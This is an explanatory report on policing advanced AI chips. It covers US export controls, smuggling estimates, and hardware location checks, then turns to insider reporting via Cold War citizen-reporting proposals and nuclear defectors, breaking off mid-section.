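# Insider reporting and hardware-based verification for monitoring advanced AI chips

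## What are compute rules, and how can a violation come to light?

Compute rules are laws, licence conditions or treaty terms that limit who may hold advanced AI chips, where, and for what use. The most developed are the US export controls on these chips, in place since October 2022, which aim chiefly to slow AI development in China. A future treaty might similarly limit the training of very large AI systems. All these rules depend on someone noticing when a chip is diverted, which is hard because chips are small, valuable and easy to resell.

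Either people or machines can detect a violation. In insider reporting, someone who learned of a violation through their work or position discloses it to an authority. Hardware-based verification uses checks built into the chips or run on them, especially checks of a chip's location.

### Why governments count chips

An advanced AI chip is a data-centre processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that performs many calculations in parallel and moves data in and out of memory quickly. The think tank CSIS, in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, contrasts these chips with the GPUs in gaming computers, which proposed US tracking rules would not cover. Researchers usually count chips in "H100-equivalents", which measure each chip's performance relative to Nvidia's H100.

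Training a leading AI model takes far more than a handful of H100 chips. According to *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025), xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster in Memphis that then held 100,000 H100s, worth about $2.5 billion. The rules are therefore mostly about quantity. Moving and running that many chips requires freight, a building, a large power supply, and staff, whereas algorithms and trained models can be sent across a border over a network.

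### The rules in December 2026

An exporter who wants to send a sufficiently powerful chip to a restricted destination must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces US export controls. BIS reviews each application either case by case or under a "presumption of denial". Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow.

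The controls have been loosened as well as tightened. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the terms for China by moving Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the new terms, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received, an independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the buyer must keep out unauthorised remote users. Stronger chips are still subject to the presumption of denial.

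Few chips now move through this legal channel. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and has since stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason. Beijing has restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology.

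The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers rented computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network is not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully make remote use of chips that nobody could lawfully ship to it. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS now requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The data centre can be anywhere in the world.

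*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule would reach this threshold, so a small data centre can meet it. Operators who already supply more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The requirement does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

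The same rule adds a licence requirement for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. (BIS writes "SI", for Super Intelligence, where everyone else writes AI, in line with an executive order.)

### Where, who and what for

A monitor may need to know where a chip is, who holds it, and what the holder does with it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call the corresponding checks end-location, end-user and end-use verification. Enforcing the current rules requires all three. The licence requirement for Malaysia depends on the chip's location. The headquarters test depends on ownership, which a shell company can hide. The remote-access control depends on use, so an operator can break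 it by selling computing time to the wrong customer even if the chip stays for years in the building named on its licence.

CSIS raised this problem as a policy argument in 2025, before the remote-access rule existed. It pointed out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and that its location would be the same in either case. Since November 2026, serving the contractor can be a violation even if no chip moves, and a location check will not detect it.

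### How much gets through

The best recent estimate of smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median is 660,000, which would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Indictments and investigative reporting already point to almost 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, which is close to the bottom of the range, and any higher figure relies on inference about undocumented cases.

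For 2024 alone, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist had earlier estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips by combining open-source evidence with a probabilistic model, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security* (2025). Data from the research firm SemiAnalysis show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China, as the news site AIAIAI.FYI reported in *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If an H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million H100s. The conversion is crude because newer chips do more work per watt, but the result falls within Epoch's range.

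The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, which reflects how little anyone knows. The *Issue Brief* on a proposed reward scheme from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) says BIS and the industry are "largely in the dark" about when and where diversion happens and who is behind it. Grunewald works at IAPS. He co-wrote both the 2024 estimate and the survey of verification methods, and he also argues for paying informants, so these sources are less independent than their number suggests.

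BIS is a small agency for a problem of this size. Its budget in fiscal year 2025 was $191 million. Epoch's median would be worth more than $16 billion at about $25,000 per chip, the value of the Memphis chips. Grunewald reported that in mid-2025 a single export control officer handled inspections and investigations for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That territory includes four of the five countries that the November rule singles out. According to CNAS (2025), the enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even after BIS took on far more work in 2022.

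Congress raised the agency's funding by 23% for 2026, and the administration has requested $450 million for 2027, well over twice the 2025 figure. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would fully close the gap. They favour methods that leave much of the work to exporters and private auditors without requiring many more government staff.

### A tip and a timed reply

Suppose a shell company in Malaysia legally imports a pallet of AI servers. Smuggling usually runs through such firms, which relabel the chips, ship them on to China and disappear, Grunewald told the publication Transformer for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A warehouse worker whose manager tells her to replace the labels is witnessing a diversion, and if she tells BIS, that is insider reporting. A government reward programme, which pays informants a share of the penalties their information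 leads to, would give her a reason to take the risk. One US bill would create such a programme for export violations. Societal verification is the related idea for treaties, in which citizens and professional groups monitor compliance alongside the official technical inspectors.

Even if no insider reports a violation, location verification can check from a distance whether a chip is where its owner says it is. Suppose the chips are meant to be in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends one of them a message and measures the round-trip time, the interval between sending the message and receiving the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules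 out any data centre on the Chinese mainland. A slower reply is much less informative, because network congestion also causes delay. A second US bill would require location checks on exported chips.

The timing is useless if another computer nearby can answer in the chip's place, so the check also needs attestation, in which a chip proves its identity or state with a secret key stored inside it. Making a check report a false location, identity or state is called spoofing. The result must also be compared with a chip registry, which records each controlled chip's serial number, owner and approved site. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS set one up. They also point out that chips can answer only after someone has installed and networked them. The check therefore misses chips boxed in a warehouse, where the relabelling happens.

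### Detecting, proving, deterring

Detecting a violation means having good reason to think one has occurred. Proving it requires evidence that will support a penalty, and deterring violations requires would-be violators to expect that trying will leave them worse off. A method can be good at one of these and poor at another.

Export violations are hard to prove because so much depends on what the seller knew. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose even civil penalties without evidence that a company had "knowledge" of the violation, as Grunewald explains. A chip that stops responding, or responds from too far away, may show that something is wrong, but it cannot show that a sales manager in another country expected this to happen. The warehouse worker might have an email that proves the manager did. But she may also be mistaken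 or have a grudge, so BIS would have to investigate before acting on her word.

BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction. If a reseller stands to make a 20% profit on a smuggled shipment, and detection always leads to the full fine, the trade loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds one in ten. The real threshold can be far higher, because a shell company that has already dissolved pays no fine and a small reseller may be unable to pay one that large. Seizure of the goods or prison would then have to provide the remaining deterrence. Avellar and Grunewald accordingly consider a check useful if it makes evasion more costly, even if evasion remains possible.

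### Who might be breaking the rules

The shell company in Malaysia is the simplest kind of violator, a smuggler motivated by profit, with few assets that the United States can reach. Larger companies have many employees, keep records, and usually own assets in the US, which makes them easier to fine. Some may be careless and others complicit. According to IAPS, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2.9 million AI chip dies that Huawei obtained through front companies. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle.

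A state can also break the rules itself or ignore violations by others. In its November rule BIS threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and new licence requirements. That threat can only work on a government that has something to lose in its trade with America. A government that had signed a treaty and was hiding a training cluster would be a harder case. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency's heavy reliance on routine inspections of facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's clandestine nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A state hiding a cluster could keep it out of any registry and interfere with the networks that carry the timing messages. It would also control the police, so an employee who reported the cluster to the domestic authorities would be reporting it to the government that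 built it.

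## How did disarmament thinkers want citizens to report violations?

It is useless for an employee to report a hidden cluster only to the government that built it. Writers on nuclear disarmament addressed this problem in the 1950s by proposing treaties that would let citizens report violations directly to an international inspectorate. Most of these writers wanted to require citizens to do so.

### Inspection by the people

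*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces the idea of citizen reporting back at least to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard. Two Americans independently developed it in more detail over the next decade or so. Lewis Bohn wrote a RAND Corporation memorandum on it in 1956. He called his approach "non-physical" inspection because inspectors would look for people's knowledge of a violation as well as for missiles and factories. In *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), the industrial engineer Seymour Melman started from the labour that a secret arsenal would require.

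An intercontinental missile then cost about $2 million to produce. At $5 an hour, including overheads, that came to 400,000 hours of work, or a year's work for 200 people. Melman thought 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any one of the world's larger land areas, so a secret programme on that scale would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years, and a single defector could expose it.

Most of Melman's book is about technical inspection, which he thought workable but incomplete. Missile guidance systems used electronic parts that any good radio supplier stocked, and nobody had a reliable way to check a declared stockpile against past production. Reports from workers would help fill these gaps. The inspectorate would publish the signs to look for, such as parts machined to the tolerances of a precision gyroscope, and people would write to it by ordinary post. Inspectors would regularly post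 test letters to themselves from all over the country to find out whether the government was stopping the letters.

The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted treaty language for citizen reporting in *World Peace Through World Law*, their plan for rewriting the UN Charter. The physicist Joseph Rotblat (1993) quotes two of its provisions in *Societal Verification*. Under the first, anyone with information about a violation "shall immediately report" it to a UN Inspection Service, and the General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and giving them and their families asylum. The second forbids any nation to penalise, directly or indirectly, a person or organisation for supplying the information.

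In 1961, Bohn proposed that every member state make it a crime to break the agreement or to keep a violation secret from the inspectorate. A government that failed to publicise these laws would itself be committing a major violation. Szilard seriously proposed rewarding informants in a story published the same year, *The Voice of the Dolphins*. The informant would receive a million dollars, tax-free, from the government she had accused, and would have to return it if her information was wrong. According to Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, she could walk into an office with her family, make a statement and receive asylum. The peace researcher Johan Galtung wanted every household to have a free radio transmitter tuned to the inspectorate's wavelength. Portnoy thought these proposals were more intrusive than necessary and preferred Melman's letters.

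In September 1960, a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would turn whole populations into an inspection force, and Khrushchev replied that he was "ready to undersign such a proposal at any time". No treaty followed. Satellites soon let governments watch each other without citizens' help, and by 1971 Portnoy found that politicians and academics had almost completely ignored citizen inspection for years.

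He himself suggested a narrow use for it. The United States and the Soviet Union were then developing missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. A satellite photograph cannot show how many warheads a missile holds, and neither side was likely to let foreign inspectors within a few feet of one, but the people who fitted the warheads would know the number.

### Rotblat's case for a legal duty

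Rotblat revived the proposal after the Cold War and named it societal verification. He had worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and later co-founded the Pugwash movement of scientists for disarmament. He argued that instruments, satellites and site visits are enough to verify a treaty that cuts nuclear arsenals to a few per cent of their size, and that for other kinds of weapon an inspection system that is 90% to 95% effective is generally good enough. But a treaty that abolishes nuclear weapons needs an error very close to zero, because a state that kept even a few bombs could blackmail the states that had given theirs up. He did not expect technical methods to achieve that.

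But a hidden arsenal, he continued, needs complex facilities and many people with specialised skills, and so does the preparation to build one. If the treaty gives every citizen the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority, and obliges each state to write this into its own law, a government that cheats runs a considerable risk that its own people will expose it early. Reporting would no longer be treason. The authority would need only a few genuine reports to open an investigation. (He conceded that inspectors would have to be more vigilant in dictatorships.)

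Citizen reporting may not close the gap that worried Rotblat, which is a few bombs, because a few bombs may not need many people. Portnoy had noticed this problem two decades earlier. If each side kept well over a thousand missiles, neither could build enough extra ones to matter without many thousands of citizens knowing. But a ban on all nuclear weapons might fail because a small group assembled three or four warheads that fit into suitcases. Melman had asked three teams to plan how to evade his inspection system. One thought a government would do best to hide existing weapons before the inspectors arrived, and Melman agreed. That team also described weapons that six men could operate.

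If each person who knows of a violation decides independently whether to report it, the chance of a report rises with the number of people who know. If *n* people know and each reports with probability *p*, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in a thousand, this is about 5% for 50 people, 63% for 1,000, and very nearly 100% for 10,000. Real participants do not decide independently. A government will choose people it trusts, watch them, and tell each of them as little as it can.

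A large hidden cluster of AI chips resembles the missile programme more than the suitcases. But most of the workers who poured its concrete and laid its cables would not know that a treaty forbade it. Melman saw the same problem in American industry, where people commonly made parts without knowing their final use.

Rotblat wanted scientists and engineers to report what they happened to learn, and also to set up organisations to watch for signs of a weapons programme. These organisations would keep a register of experts and note when someone changed employer or stopped publishing. They would also look for university projects with no proper justification, departments that hired more young engineers than their stated work required, and bulk purchases of certain equipment. Rotblat thought they could do this without appearing to spy on colleagues, which is optimistic, since a register of who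 has stopped publishing is a form of surveillance. The large advantage over waiting for a defector is that nobody inside the secret programme has to talk. But the method depends on openness. Rotblat expected the treaty to close or convert weapons laboratories such as Livermore in California, after which a scientist who worked in secret would stand out. The method is much less informative where scientists normally keep their work secret for commercial reasons.

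### Would people report?

Melman wanted evidence on this, and the sociologist William Evan designed a poll for Melman's book. In March 1958 the American Institute of Public Opinion (George Gallup's firm), its affiliates in four countries and the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri* interviewed 3,629 people in person. They asked three questions. Would you favour a worldwide organisation that made sure, by regular inspections, that no nation made nuclear bombs or missiles? Would you favour making it each person's duty to report secret attempts? And if you knew that someone in your country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons, would you report it to the organisation's office there? The table gives the percentage who said yes.

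| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 | 56 |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 | 44 |
| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 | 57 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 | 71 |
| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 | 60 |
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 | 72 |

Evan had expected support to fall from each question to the next, as the commitment became more personal. It did in four countries, but in the United States it rose. The comments that Americans volunteered suggest why. Some opposed the inspection body because they did not trust the Russians, yet many said they would report because people should obey the law. Evan also questioned 76 New York members of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation he chose because he expected its members to put the nation first,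 and 59% said they would report. People who said yes to the third question may therefore have done so more out of respect for the law than out of loyalty to humanity.

Among scientists and engineers, 84% said they would report violations, compared with 69% of other respondents. Rotblat called the difference significant and concluded that scientists and engineers were the key group. He may be right, but the 84% comes from only 51 people, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way. The figure also pools six very different countries, which can hide differences between them. For example, Rotblat remarked that men and women answered alike. This is true of the six samples combined, but in India 69% of men and 44% of women would report, while in Japan women were more willing than men. If few of the 51 scientists and engineers were British, the low British score explains part of their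 lead over the other respondents.

The poll does not show whether people would actually report violations. Its question did not mention the risk of prison, dismissal or disapproval from neighbours. Evan himself suspected that people held only weak opinions on such an unfamiliar proposal. Portnoy pointed out that nobody knows how many respondents understood "someone" to include their own government. Reporting a gang of bomb-makers is much easier than reporting the ministry of defence. The poll also did not cover the Soviet Union or its allies.

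Melman answered that if only half of those who said they would report violations did so, that would still be massive support. By the arithmetic above, even one person in a thousand could be enough for a large programme. But the people who matter are those a government has selected for secret work, and a sample of the general public provides very little evidence about them.

### Loyalty, hoaxes and money

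Rotblat took seriously the charge that citizens who report violations are disloyal. Children do not tell on their siblings, trade unionists shun a colleague who informs, and states imprison people who reveal military secrets, as Israel did with Mordechai Vanunu. He replied that loyalties have always widened, from the family to the profession and the nation, as people came to depend on larger groups for their safety. Nuclear weapons threaten everyone, so the next loyalty should be to mankind. Portnoy argued instead that a government signs an agreement because it serves the country, so a citizen who reports cheating can think of herself as a patriot. This argument is weaker once the government has decided that the agreement no longer serves the country. Portnoy admitted that people who face contradictory policies will tend to do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seem to justify the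 violation.

A treaty could at least change the law on reporting violations. *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, explains that most countries would now treat such a report as espionage or treason. Russia's 2012 treason law even covers help to an international organisation that acts against Russian security. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for changing national law by treaty, since it obliges its members to pass criminal laws that bind their citizens. The experts whom the Initiative brought together accepted this precedent, but they insisted that any protection must exclude people who disclose classified information. That exclusion would defeat most of the purpose, because a government that is hiding bombs will certainly classify the fact.

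Rotblat worried that a flood of false reports could overwhelm the inspectors or set off an international crisis, and that a government planning to cheat might send them on purpose to discredit the system. He compared the problem to hoax bomb calls, which societies have learned to live with, and proposed that the authority check each informant's good faith before acting and perhaps punish deliberate lies. Portnoy had cited the European Commission on Human Rights as an institution that already coped with this kind of problem. It had received over 4,600 applications since 1953 and rejected about 95% of them without asking the accused government for comment. Only about 18 cases went on to a court or a committee of ministers.

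Portnoy thought screening could work, and he was probably right that it could handle the volume of reports. His comparison with human rights complaints is weaker on the danger of a crisis, because a report of hidden missiles can't wait for years as those complaints can. In his scheme, reports about one country would go to its adversary, which would compare them with its satellite photographs and other intelligence before deciding whether to demand an explanation. He saw that this might expose legitimate secrets and give the adversary a pretext for spying, and he recommended that citizens' reports at first only supplement ordinary inspection. Screening requires an independent way to test what informants say in any case.

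The writers disagreed about payment. Clark and Sohn, Bohn and Szilard all wanted rewards. Rotblat would cover expenses, but he thought that larger sums might encourage false reports and that people should report out of moral obligation. Szilard's refund rule partly addresses the worry about false reports, since an informant who invents a violation does not get to keep the money. It does not solve the practical problem, raised by Portnoy, of how to deliver a reward or get the informant out if her government is hostile. None of these writers had much evidence about how money affects the quality of tips, but modern reward programmes provide some.

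Rotblat's rule that the authority should disregard every anonymous report is harder to defend. It would reduce hoaxes, but it would also silence the people with the most to lose, who are often the ones closest to the secret. Bohn, by contrast, had wanted telephone offices that could take anonymous calls despite wiretaps. The content of a report ought to matter as well as its source. An inspector can check an unsigned letter that gives the address of a building and describes the machinery inside, whereas a vague accusation rests entirely on the credibility of the person who makes it. As a middle course, a neutral clearinghouse could remove anything that identifies the informant before passing the information on. The Nuclear Threat Initiative suggested this for data from phones, and it would suit letters too.

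### A right or a duty

Clark and Sohn's draft and Rotblat's chapter treat the right to report and the duty to report as a pair, but the two are quite different. A right protects someone who wants to speak, while a duty, particularly in Bohn's version, makes a criminal of someone who keeps quiet, perhaps because she is unsure of what she saw, afraid for her family, or unwilling to inform on a friend. Punishing silence also teaches citizens to watch one another, a habit that several twentieth-century governments exploited.

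The best argument for a legal duty to report is that it helps the informant, who can tell her colleagues that she had no choice. If she was already inclined to report, the duty may feel more like an excuse than coercion. Rotblat expected the stigma of spying to disappear once the law required reporting. The Americans who told Evan's interviewers that a citizen should obey the law lend this some support.

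Threatening to punish citizens who fail to report violations probably adds little. Portnoy doubted that making silence a crime would secure cooperation, and there are other reasons to doubt it. A government that is cheating won't prosecute people for keeping its secret, so the threat would be real only in states that comply with the treaty, where citizens have the least to report. It could also discourage reporting, because a technician who had kept quiet for two years would have to confess to a crime to come forward. A right to report, with protection from punishment, avoids these problems and keeps most of the benefit. If a duty is wanted as well, the law could declare one without penalizing people who fail to fulfill it.

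### The revival, and its critics

Interest returned after 2010 because of smartphones. Rose Gottemoeller, then the acting US under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that phone sensors might let citizens help detect treaty violations (Bansak 2012). Bansak imagined whole populations downloading an app that turned their phones into earthquake detectors, which together could monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Gottemoeller warned of technical, legal and political barriers.

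By 2014, the Nuclear Threat Initiative had redefined societal verification as states or international organisations using information generated by individuals and expert communities. It explicitly did not want to turn citizens into "whistleblowers or amateur spies". Under the new definition, a government might observe what people already post or mobilise them to collect something new. An analyst might notice a missile launcher in the background of a photograph uploaded by someone unaware of its significance, whereas Melman's machinist knew that he was making a forbidden part. Relying on such unwitting sources avoids most of the trouble over treason, but it gives up the inside knowledge that made the original idea attractive.

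Societal verification through social media is vulnerable to misinformation. Bryan Lee, who belonged to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's working group, argued in WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media* that posts on social networks are not anonymous, that states control the gateways to the internet, and that supporters of a weapons programme can use the same tools to spread falsehoods. Lee wanted to replace inspection by the people with help from selected experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gave two examples of errors. Internet users misidentified several suspects after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, and a study that relied on Chinese social media without the expertise to check it concluded that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear weapons. But social media users are sometimes both accurate and quick. According to *The potential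 and pitfalls of societal verification*, by Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim, Facebook users reported the 2012 theft of radioactive material from the site of a planned Egyptian nuclear plant hours before the state-controlled media did.

Al-Sayed (2022), in *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*, makes a more political criticism, rejecting the assumption that more transparency almost surely means more security. Al-Sayed argues that today's prominent efforts do little to reduce nuclear danger and that states have co-opted them to serve American and Western interests. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian describe how this happens. Analysts, most of them in the United States and Western Europe, start with the countries that already worry their governments, buy satellite images of them and publish what they find. Politicians then call for an investigation, which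 raises new questions about the same countries, and anything a state has hidden counts as suspicious. Some people also think transparency can encourage an arms race.

This is a good objection to the choice of targets, but it does not show that the findings are false, since analysts can be right about one bomb factory while ignoring another. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian would like something closer to Rotblat's idea, with citizens holding their own governments to account under a law that binds every state. During the 2017 negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, Glaser, Mian and another colleague proposed a "Rotblat clause" to protect citizens who report violations, but the states did not adopt it.

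For chips, it matters whether the rules come from a shared treaty or from one country's policy. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, the Indian contributor to the discussion by Ibrahim and colleagues, observes that many people in developing countries see arms control as a tool of Western domination and might not want to help with it, even if it were safe to do so. Export controls are US law, and China never agreed to them. A Malaysian warehouse worker who tips off BIS is helping one state against another, so Rotblat's appeal to mankind gives her little reason to act.

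Citizens might report violations out of self-interest. Jamal Khaer Ibrahim, the Malaysian contributor, thought the argument for non-proliferation was probably the wrong way to persuade people in developing countries, and that a legal duty alone would not overcome their cynicism. He put more hope in professionals with something at stake. In 2004, investigators looked into a Malaysian precision-engineering firm over its alleged role in making parts for Libya's uranium-enrichment programme. Partly as a result, Malaysia passed a strict export-control law in 2010 with heavy penalties, which gives engineers there a reason of their own to be wary of suspicious orders.

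## Can informants expose a violation that their own government backs?

An engineer in Malaysia who reports a suspicious order helps enforce her own country's law. If her government were behind the order, reporting it would probably be illegal. Rotblat knew that most people expected citizen reporting to fail under a dictatorship, but he thought the question deserved closer study. His example was Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

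### Rotblat's Iraq

Rotblat imagined that nearly every other state had already agreed to a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. If Iraq refused to join, the others would take this as a declaration that it wanted a bomb and would respond with sanctions and strict import controls. If it joined, it would have to make reporting violations a legal right and duty and let the international authority open monitoring offices in the country. Iraqis could then report more easily, and Rotblat thought a violation would be much less likely to go undetected.

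If Iraq refuses to join, other states must rely entirely on import controls. If it joins, informants can help, but their usefulness depends almost entirely on the government's cooperation. A government can pass the required law and still station a secret policeman across the street from the monitoring office, and it appoints the judges who are supposed to protect informants. The offices might be more useful as a test of the government. If Iraq closed one or arrested people who visited it, other states would have grounds for suspicion even if no citizen had managed to report anything.

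Iraq later hosted something like Rotblat's offices. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from UNSCOM, a United Nations commission, spent years there looking for forbidden weapons. But no Iraqi law protected citizens who talked to them, and the most important Iraqi informant of those years talked to them in Jordan.

### Three informants who got out

Hussein Kamel was Saddam's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons programmes. He defected on 8 August 1995, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, from Britain's Iraq Inquiry. Two weeks later he talked for three hours in Amman with UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, and two other officials. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records him saying that Iraq had developed its uranium centrifuges at a site called Rashdiya and had lied about the location. He said Iraq had kept blueprints and moulds for missiles, and that an elite guard unit was hiding two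 missile launchers. He also said that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles.

Kamel's departure probably led to more disclosure than his testimony did. The inspectors already knew much of what he told them. When they asked about missile warheads filled with biological agents, Ekéus suggested the number, 25, and Kamel agreed. But after Kamel reached Jordan, Iraq handed over hundreds of thousands of pages about its nuclear programme (United Nations, 1995). Ekéus told him, "when you left the country, they started to change policy".

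The inspectors learned from the documents, many of them from a chicken farm, that they had missed far more than they suspected. But the biological papers described only research and not how to put germs into warheads, according to an account published by PBS. The inspectors also deserve part of the credit for what Iraq eventually admitted. On 1 July, five weeks before Kamel fled, Iraq admitted producing biological agents in bulk after UNSCOM confronted it with evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use.

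Kamel's hosts soon lost interest in him. The Independent's *Vengeance is family affair for Saddam* describes him as close to a nervous breakdown by early 1996. King Hussein of Jordan wanted him to leave, and other Arab leaders, the Iraqi opposition and the United States had all rejected him. Saddam then offered him immunity, and Kamel went home. *Iraqi traitors fly home to death* (Cockburn, 1996), citing an Iraqi government statement, reports that some of his relatives killed him and two of his brothers within days.

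Mordechai Vanunu was a much more junior figure, a technician at Dimona, Israel's nuclear research centre. He smuggled a camera into an underground plant there and took more than 60 photographs. He lost his job in 1985 and left Israel in January 1986 with his films and notes, according to the indictment cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Peace Group Voices 'Profound Shock' at Vanunu Spy Conviction*. Later that year he told his story to Peter Hounam, a reporter for the *Sunday Times*.

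The newspaper had scientists check Vanunu's account. Theodore Taylor, who had designed American bombs, studied the photographs and a transcript. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at the British weapons laboratory, questioned Vanunu in person and found that the flow rates he quoted matched his claim that the plant made 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs. *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986) reported the scientists' calculation that Israel had assembled between 100 and 200 weapons, ten times the earlier estimate.

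The checking took about a month, during which Israel caught Vanunu. Hounam recalled in Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu* that the delay upset Vanunu, who began going for walks alone in London. On one walk he met an Israeli agent posing as an American tourist. She persuaded him to fly to Rome, where her colleagues drugged him and put him on a boat to Israel. The story appeared five days after he flew to Rome. A court sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage, and he spent nearly 12 of them in solitary confinement. After his release, Israel forbade him to leave the country or talk to foreigners, and later jailed him again for talking to them, according to Index on Censorship.

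Vanunu's disclosure did not stop the plant. By 2004 Hounam thought Israel could have made at least another 100 to 200 weapons. Israel has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the secret Vanunu exposed was not a treaty violation, and no inspectorate could act on it.

Vladimir Pasechnik disclosed a treaty violation by his own government. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then built Biopreparat, a huge network of secret laboratories with a civilian cover story. Pasechnik directed one of its institutes. In October 1989 he defected to Britain while visiting France and told British intelligence that the network was developing genetically engineered pathogens.

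Britain and America protested privately in May 1990. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses Kremlin documents to show that Soviet officials met twice in July to draft the foreign minister's reply, which included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Western experts did not get into the laboratories until January 1991, 15 months after Pasechnik defected, and they left more suspicious than before. The concealment continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. A second defector, Ken Alibek, the programme's deputy scientific head, confirmed Pasechnik's account in 1992, according to Saxon (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*. Pasechnik lived safely in England until he died of a stroke in 2001.

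Vanunu, Pasechnik and Kamel all made their disclosures after leaving their countries. Flight is probably less important than the public record suggests, because intelligence services don't publicize agents who stay at home and are never caught. But these cases suggest that reporting on one's own government from inside the country is very dangerous. Hounam told the Israeli court that Vanunu would have been arrested for anything he tried in Israel. Each of the three also had a chance to leave that most employees of a secret programme lack. Israel had let Vanunu leave, Moscow trusted Pasechnik to travel, and Kamel was one of the most powerful men in Iraq.

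### How a state keeps insiders quiet

A government that backs a violation can limit how many people know enough to report it. Even managers in Biopreparat lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions on weapons. In Iraq, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy chemical weapons, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a US presidential inquiry into intelligence failures. Many Iraqi insiders could therefore have honestly reported that a programme still existed after it had ended.

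Work in an AI data centre can be compartmentalised in the same way. A technician can read the model number on a server but may not know whether the chips inside came with a licence. An accountant sees payments to a reseller but never enters the building. Someone who schedules computing jobs might know that one of them is a forbidden training run, if the job is labelled accurately.

A government can use relatives to pressure informants who have already escaped, so an informant with a visa still has a great deal to lose if her parents remain at home. After the kidnapping, Israeli agents visited one of Vanunu's brothers and told him he would never see Mordechai again. Vanunu's brother Meir later sought asylum in Britain.

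### A technician in a Chinese data centre

For monitoring chips, these methods matter most in China. Suppose a technician there sees that her employer's servers contain Nvidia chips that nobody could legally have exported to the company, and she considers emailing a photograph to BIS. US export rules would be the only law the company had clearly broken, and two Chinese laws would apply to her.

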